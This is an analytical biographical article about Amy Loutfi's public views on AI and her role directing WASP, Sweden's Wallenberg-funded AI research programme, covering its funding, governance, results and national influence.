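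In *AI i praktiken* (AI in practice), slides for a meeting of Swedish universities, Miles (2025), a project manager at Örebro, asks whether ordinary users need to know anything about AI. Miles answers by quoting Loutfi, who offers a more cautious image. She had heard someone compare AI to a car, and agreed that people should be able to get a licence to use it without having to know exactly how it works or how to repair it.

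The licence matters in this comparison because a learner driver has to study the rules and practise before driving alone. Loutfi's remark does not specify what the equivalent for AI would be. The comparison is also imperfect because drivers usually notice when a car breaks down, while a wrong answer from an AI system can look just like a right one. In the quiz experiment with the robot Pepper, most participants could not tell whether the robot had failed or their own English was at fault. AI users may therefore need to know more about how AI goes wrong than drivers need to know about engines.

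At AI Days, a week of seminars, workshops and exhibitions at the university, Loutfi said she would answer yes if asked whether AI was hyped, and no if asked again. In Örebro University's *AI Days broadens the view of AI*, she explained this by pointing to the dotcom years, when some things were hyped but the internet did not disappear. She expected AI to become less visible over time and work in the background, as digital technology does now.

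The comparison shows only that a technology can outlast the excitement around it. It can't show which of today's products will last, and Loutfi did not say it could. She said the question needed scientific study, and that this was the reason for holding AI Days.

The week had seven themes, including law, music, lifelong learning and cyber security. Loutfi hoped this breadth would show visitors that people can approach AI from many perspectives. She also wanted them to see universities as places that spread knowledge and where people can disagree. "It's important that we don't always agree", she said. Her colleague Alberto Giaretta, who ran the cyber security theme, told visitors that enrolment in his course for professionals had grown from 5 to 250.

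Loutfi's 2023 Oslo slides similarly end with advice to find the right use case and to "nuance your AI". The word "competence" appears three times in a row. The slide is headed "From the Panel", so the points may sum up a group discussion as well as her own opinion.

She discussed work and learning again in two Swedish podcasts in November 2025. In WASP's summary, *Amy Loutfi featured in two national podcasts on the future of AI* (2025), she presents AI as a way to strengthen human ability rather than replace it. She also talked about how AI can support learning and why some people use it "in secret", but the summary doesn't include her explanation. She thought Swedish organisations now had to move from pilot projects to real use. She was more impatient than in 2018, when she saw some advantage in not going first.

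### Risk, trust and regulation

Loutfi has spoken about fear of AI more often than about particular dangers. At the 2018 Stockholm debate, the panel discussed the belief that AI would cause mass unemployment and the hope that it would solve global problems. Loutfi called for more knowledge, more dialogue and "less fearmongering", and for a stronger focus on the role of humans, not just on technology. Afterwards she said society needed forums for dealing with the fears that come before any major change.

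Discussion can correct mistaken fears, but well-founded ones also need a response such as a safeguard or a rule. The university's report of the debate does not record which fears Loutfi considered well founded. Damberg, the minister, rather than Loutfi, raised AI's "moral and ethical dilemmas", and at AI Days it was Giaretta who spoke about the threat to cyber security.

Loutfi has said little in print about whether the public should trust AI systems or who should answer for the harm they cause. Her research group has measured how much people trust a misbehaving robot, but those results are not a view on policy. Her call for a focus on humans comes closest to a statement on responsibility, but it is too general to establish who is liable when a system fails.

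Regulation came up in January 2026 on a podcast from Zenseact, a Swedish developer of software for self-driving cars. The description of the episode, *Punching above its weight* (2026), lists cultural views of AI and the role of regulation and data in innovation among the topics, but does not include Loutfi's opinions on them.

Colleagues at Örebro have been more direct on some of these questions. In the slides that include the car comparison, Miles also quotes the economist Magnus Lodefalk, who says that people who know AI will take the jobs, rather than AI itself. Jennifer Renoux, a computer scientist at AASS, argues in the same slides that people vote on the economy, the environment and welfare, and must be able to influence how AI is developed and used in the same way.

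## Directing WASP and advising on national policy

Loutfi coordinated AI at one university until January 2025, when she became director of WASP, which funds research at eight universities. The programme has a total budget of SEK 7.2 billion and will run until at least 2034.

### From recruitment to the directorship

Loutfi had worked in WASP for years before she led it. The programme added a research group at Örebro around 2018, when it expanded into AI, and she was the university's first representative. She later became co-director of recruitment, helping to bring researchers to Sweden from abroad. She also led a work area in WASP-ED, a sister programme that helps Swedish universities teach AI across all disciplines.

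Loutfi succeeded Anders Ynnerman, a professor of scientific visualisation at Linköping University who had been WASP's director since July 2020. He now chairs the programme's board, to which she reports.

The directorship is based at Linköping, WASP's host university. Örebro remains Loutfi's main employer, and she does research at both universities. Johan Schnürer, Örebro's vice-chancellor, expected the arrangement to strengthen the two universities' collaboration on AI, according to Örebro University.

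### Who pays and who takes part

The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, Sweden's largest private funder of scientific research, provides SEK 6.2 billion of WASP's SEK 7.2 billion in funding. The partner universities and Swedish industry provide the rest.

WASP was much smaller when it launched in 2015. It covered only autonomous systems and aimed to admit 200 doctoral students and recruit 16 senior researchers. It later expanded into software, AI and cyber security, and each addition brought more money or a longer timetable.

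| Stage | From the foundation (SEK billion) | Total (SEK billion) | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2015 | – | 1.8 | 2025 |
| After a donation that included cyber security | 4.9 | 6.2 | 2031 |
| November 2024 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 2031 |
| Mid-2026 | 6.2 | 7.2 | at least 2034 |

The foundation has therefore added SEK 1.1 billion to WASP and extended it by at least three years since the programme announced Loutfi's appointment. Over the same period, the contribution from universities and companies fell from SEK 1.4 billion to 1.0 billion, and the foundation's share of the total rose from 78% to 86%. By these figures, WASP depends more on one donor than it did when she took over, though a change in accounting could explain part of the difference. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP*, a profile of the programme, still gives the 2024 figures.

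The six partner universities are Chalmers, KTH, Linköping, Lund, Umeå and, since February 2026, Uppsala. Örebro and Luleå have affiliated research groups. Each partner has a seat on the board, as Uppsala University (2026) noted when it moved from affiliate to partner. Örebro, Loutfi's main employer, does not have one. WASP reports that around 80 companies and other organisations also collaborate with the programme.

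### How the graduate school and recruitment work

WASP's graduate school supplements the universities' ordinary doctoral programmes. Its students take shared courses at several universities, go on two study trips abroad and can apply to spend up to six months with a foreign research group. The only compulsory course covers the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI. WASP shares this course with WASP-HS, a separate Wallenberg programme for the humanities and social sciences.

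Most doctoral students work full time at a university. Industrial doctoral students keep a job at a company and split their working week between it and a university. A smaller group has funding from outside WASP but takes the same courses.

For an industrial doctorate, the company and the university apply together and name the candidate. WASP offered up to 15 such projects in 2025. It judged applications on the candidate's qualifications, the scientific quality of the project, its relevance to industry and the experience of both supervisors. Each project had to address a fundamental research problem and could not consist only of application development. Without that condition, the foundation's money could pay for product development that companies would have done anyway.

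Erik Coelingh, chief technology officer of Zenseact, one of the participating companies, said that the company was building methods from doctoral work into the simulations it uses to test driving software. His firm benefits from the scheme, but his example is specific enough to show research reaching a product team.

WASP recruits through open calls for researchers at every level from assistant professor to full professor. The standard package funds the newcomer's salary for four years, one or two doctoral students for four years, and two postdoctoral researchers for two years each. WASP wants candidates with substantial international experience, because moving professors between Swedish universities would not increase the number in the country.

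### Results against the aims

In 2025 WASP published *WASP Impact*, a review of its first ten years, with counts up to April 2025. Loutfi gave newer figures for doctoral students in her *Summer letter from WASP program director* (2026).

| | Aim | April 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral graduates | 600 | more than 180 | 280 |
| Industrial graduates among them | 150 | no figure | no figure |
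| Senior researchers recruited | 80 | 75 | 83 |

WASP met its recruitment target about five years before the original 2031 deadline. Loutfi can take some credit as a former co-director of recruitment, and she told the foundation that international recruitment had "exceeded our expectations". The minority gender made up 17% of the 41 recruits before the programme set up a diversity group in 2021, and 26% of the 34 recruits in 2022–2025. These figures count arrivals, so they don't show how many recruits stayed once the package ran out or how good their research was.

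The target of 600 doctoral graduates is further off. WASP needs another 320, so about two-thirds of the 488 students active in June 2026 have to finish. Ynnerman put the average pace at one new doctor a week. At that rate WASP would reach the target in the second half of 2032, after the old end date but before the new one. The pace has probably risen since his estimate, because the total grew by up to 100 in the 14 months to June 2026.

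Progress towards 150 industrial graduates is harder to judge. *WASP Impact* charts the number of industrial students admitted but gives no separate count of those who have graduated. The gap matters because the industrial doctorate is one of WASP's main ways of getting research into companies.

Other results in the review are encouraging. Nearly half of WASP's publications had a co-author abroad and a quarter had one in industry. A majority of its graduates went to work in industry, and most stayed in Sweden. But WASP compiled the review itself, from contributions by experts in the fields it covers, and many of the people quoted in it have WASP funding or posts. The figures also cannot show how many of these students would have taken a doctorate without the programme. An independent evaluation would have to estimate that, perhaps by comparing Sweden with similar countries that had no such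 programme.

Ynnerman told the foundation that the value of WASP is "a little tricky to communicate", because a programme for general-purpose technology can be said to matter for almost everything. He also said that large companies can usually recruit people with the right skills, while small and medium-sized ones, which might benefit most, find it harder. Loutfi had aimed the AI Impact Lab in Örebro at much the same organisations.

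### What the director can decide

According to WASP's *Organization and governance*, the director reports to the board, and several management groups work under the director. Loutfi also chairs the 13-member executive committee, which brings together the heads of the main activities and researchers from all eight universities. Three co-directors handle collaborations, research programme coordination and programme management.

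WASP's board decides on funding even for small sums, such as the cost of a visiting scholar, which is capped at SEK 1 million. A research management group sends Loutfi a written recommendation, and the board then decides at its next meeting (WASP, 2025). The board also makes the final decision on applications for affiliated doctoral positions.

Loutfi has more influence over larger ventures such as research arenas. An arena is a shared facility, typically led by a company, where academics and firms test ideas on real equipment or data. Proposals for a new one pass through these steps:

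1. The applicants send the director a presentation of no more than three pages.
2. The group that manages the arenas reviews it and, if the idea looks good, invites a full application for three years of operation.
3. The same group reviews the full application and presents it to the executive committee.
4. If both are in favour, they recommend it to the board, which decides.

As chair of the executive committee, Loutfi can help shape a proposal or stop it before it reaches the board, but she cannot approve it alone. *WASP Impact* attributes quick recruitment decisions to the small management team's "clear mandate from the foundation", so she presumably has more freedom in daily operations than the formal rules suggest.

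The foundation makes the largest decisions, including how much money WASP gets and which new fields it enters. When Uppsala became a partner, Loutfi called it "a natural next step" and attributed the decision to the foundation.

### New initiatives since 2025

When WASP announced her appointment, Loutfi said the plan was "to gain momentum through acceleration". She promised new initiatives and a continued push for visibility. She set no numerical targets, so it is easier to compare the plan with what happened than to measure its success.

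The first new agreement came within two months, on 26 February 2025, when the national academic AI initiatives of Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Norway signed a letter of intent in Stockholm to cooperate on research, education and innovation. WASP described it as the first agreement of its kind. A letter of intent commits the partners to very little, and its value depends on the joint projects that follow.

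A larger sum went to NEST, the WASP scheme that Ynnerman started in 2021 for teams that combine several disciplines. In January 2026 WASP (2026) opened a call worth SEK 140 million for up to seven teams. Each team has three to five lead researchers and can receive up to SEK 20 million over five years. Suggested topics range from safe AI systems to brain-inspired computing. A panel of international experts ranks the applications, and the board was due to announce its choice in December 2026.

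The most visible launch was a Swedish language model. Sara Mazur, executive director of the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, presented it on 20 February 2026 at a press conference with Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and two other ministers. The model is the first project of WARA AI-TRICS, a new arena for training and running AI systems at large scale. WASP is paying up to SEK 30 million for the project, whose total funding may reach SEK 40 million, according to the foundation's *New initiative aims to give Sweden its own large-scale AI language model* (2026). The computing power comes from Berzelius, a supercomputer in Linköping that the foundation also paid for.

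Sweden already had GPT-SW3, the first large language model for the Nordic languages, which an older WASP arena had helped to train. The new project differs mainly in its data. Authors, book publishers and news organisations are contributing edited text while keeping their copyright, and the government will supply public data. NAISS (2026), the national organisation for academic supercomputing, said that the project would let researchers study how good a model can become with access to copyrighted text. Its director, Erik Lindahl, wanted rights holders to receive fair payment if companies build commercial products on the result.

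SEK 40 million is about 0.6% of WASP's total budget, and the model is unlikely to rival the leading commercial ones in general ability. The copyright arrangement may be more useful than the model, because other small countries could adopt it.

WASP has also grown. *WASP Impact* described four active research arenas, and the foundation's profile lists a fifth, for medicine. In her summer letter, Loutfi wrote that the WASP community had nearly 1,300 researchers and that courses in cyber security and in AI and software were being planned.

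These events broadly match what she promised, but she was solely responsible for few of them. The foundation provided the extra money and admitted Uppsala. AI for Science, which promotes AI methods in other fields of research, began with a SEK 70 million grant in June 2024, before she took over. NAISS credits the foundation with starting the language model, while the foundation credits researchers working with authors, publishers and the news media.

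### One foundation and national priorities

WASP gives a private foundation considerable influence over which subjects Swedish academics study. It is the largest of six strategic programmes the foundation runs in areas it "considers to be of great importance for Sweden's development". Voters have no say in choosing these areas, although most of the researchers work at public universities.

*WASP Impact* itself contains some of the best evidence of this influence. Its chapter on mathematics reports that the programme has "significantly changed Swedish mathematics" and that AI is now at the centre of attention in the departments involved. The review presents this as a success, but a mathematician in an unrelated field might see it as a loss if posts and students have gone to AI instead.

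The influence also extends to the universities' own money. In WASP's grants for NEST teams, the foundation caps its payment for overheads at 25% of direct costs. If a project has direct costs of SEK 1 million and overheads of SEK 400,000, the grant covers SEK 250,000 of the overheads and the university has to pay the other SEK 150,000 from its own funds. Helena Lindgren, a computer scientist in Umeå, said that matching funds had helped her department manage higher staffing costs.

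There are good replies to this concern. Universities choose to take part, and researchers propose their own projects within broad themes. Ynnerman argues that WASP's founders "had a sensitive antenna" for what would become important, since they started before ChatGPT and the boom that followed. The government's AI Commission, in its roadmap as quoted by WASP, called WASP the country's "most significant" research development programme and asked for further large national investments. The foundation's early decision to fund AI looks right in hindsight, though its next choice could still be wrong.

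The programme and its funder, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, are also closely linked. In January 2025 Ynnerman became the foundation's director of strategic research, with overall responsibility for its six programmes, while chairing WASP's board. He will become deputy executive director at the turn of 2026–27, according to the foundation's *New Leadership for the Wallenberg Foundations* (2026). Sara Mazur, the departing executive director, is a former chair of WASP's board. Loutfi also has a grant from the foundation, which named her a Wallenberg Scholar in 2024. The award is worth up to SEK 20 million over five years for independent research.

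Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small country with one dominant private funder, and they make coordination easier. They are not evidence that anyone has made a bad decision. But people whose positions and grants come from the foundation have little incentive to question its priorities, which makes the lack of a published outside evaluation more serious.

### The academy, the restart plan and advisory posts

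Loutfi's other national roles are smaller. The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences elected her a member in 2020. That April, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, she was part of a group that used the newspaper Dagens Nyheter to announce a plan for restarting Sweden. Her membership of the group does not show which proposals were hers.

She has had a clearer route into policy through WASP and its sister programme. In its roadmap, the AI Commission recommended building on WASP-ED's work to introduce AI into all higher education, and the government presented the Swedish language model together with its AI strategy. In both cases, institutions she helped to lead had a part in national policy, though she held no government post.

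BriefGlance's *EAIGG Taps European Leaders for Global Ethical AI Governance Push* lists her as a member of a new advisory council at EAIGG, an international group on ethical AI governance. The article misspells her surname and is weak evidence on its own. EAIGG is not a government body, so a seat on its council would not make her an adviser to the Swedish state.
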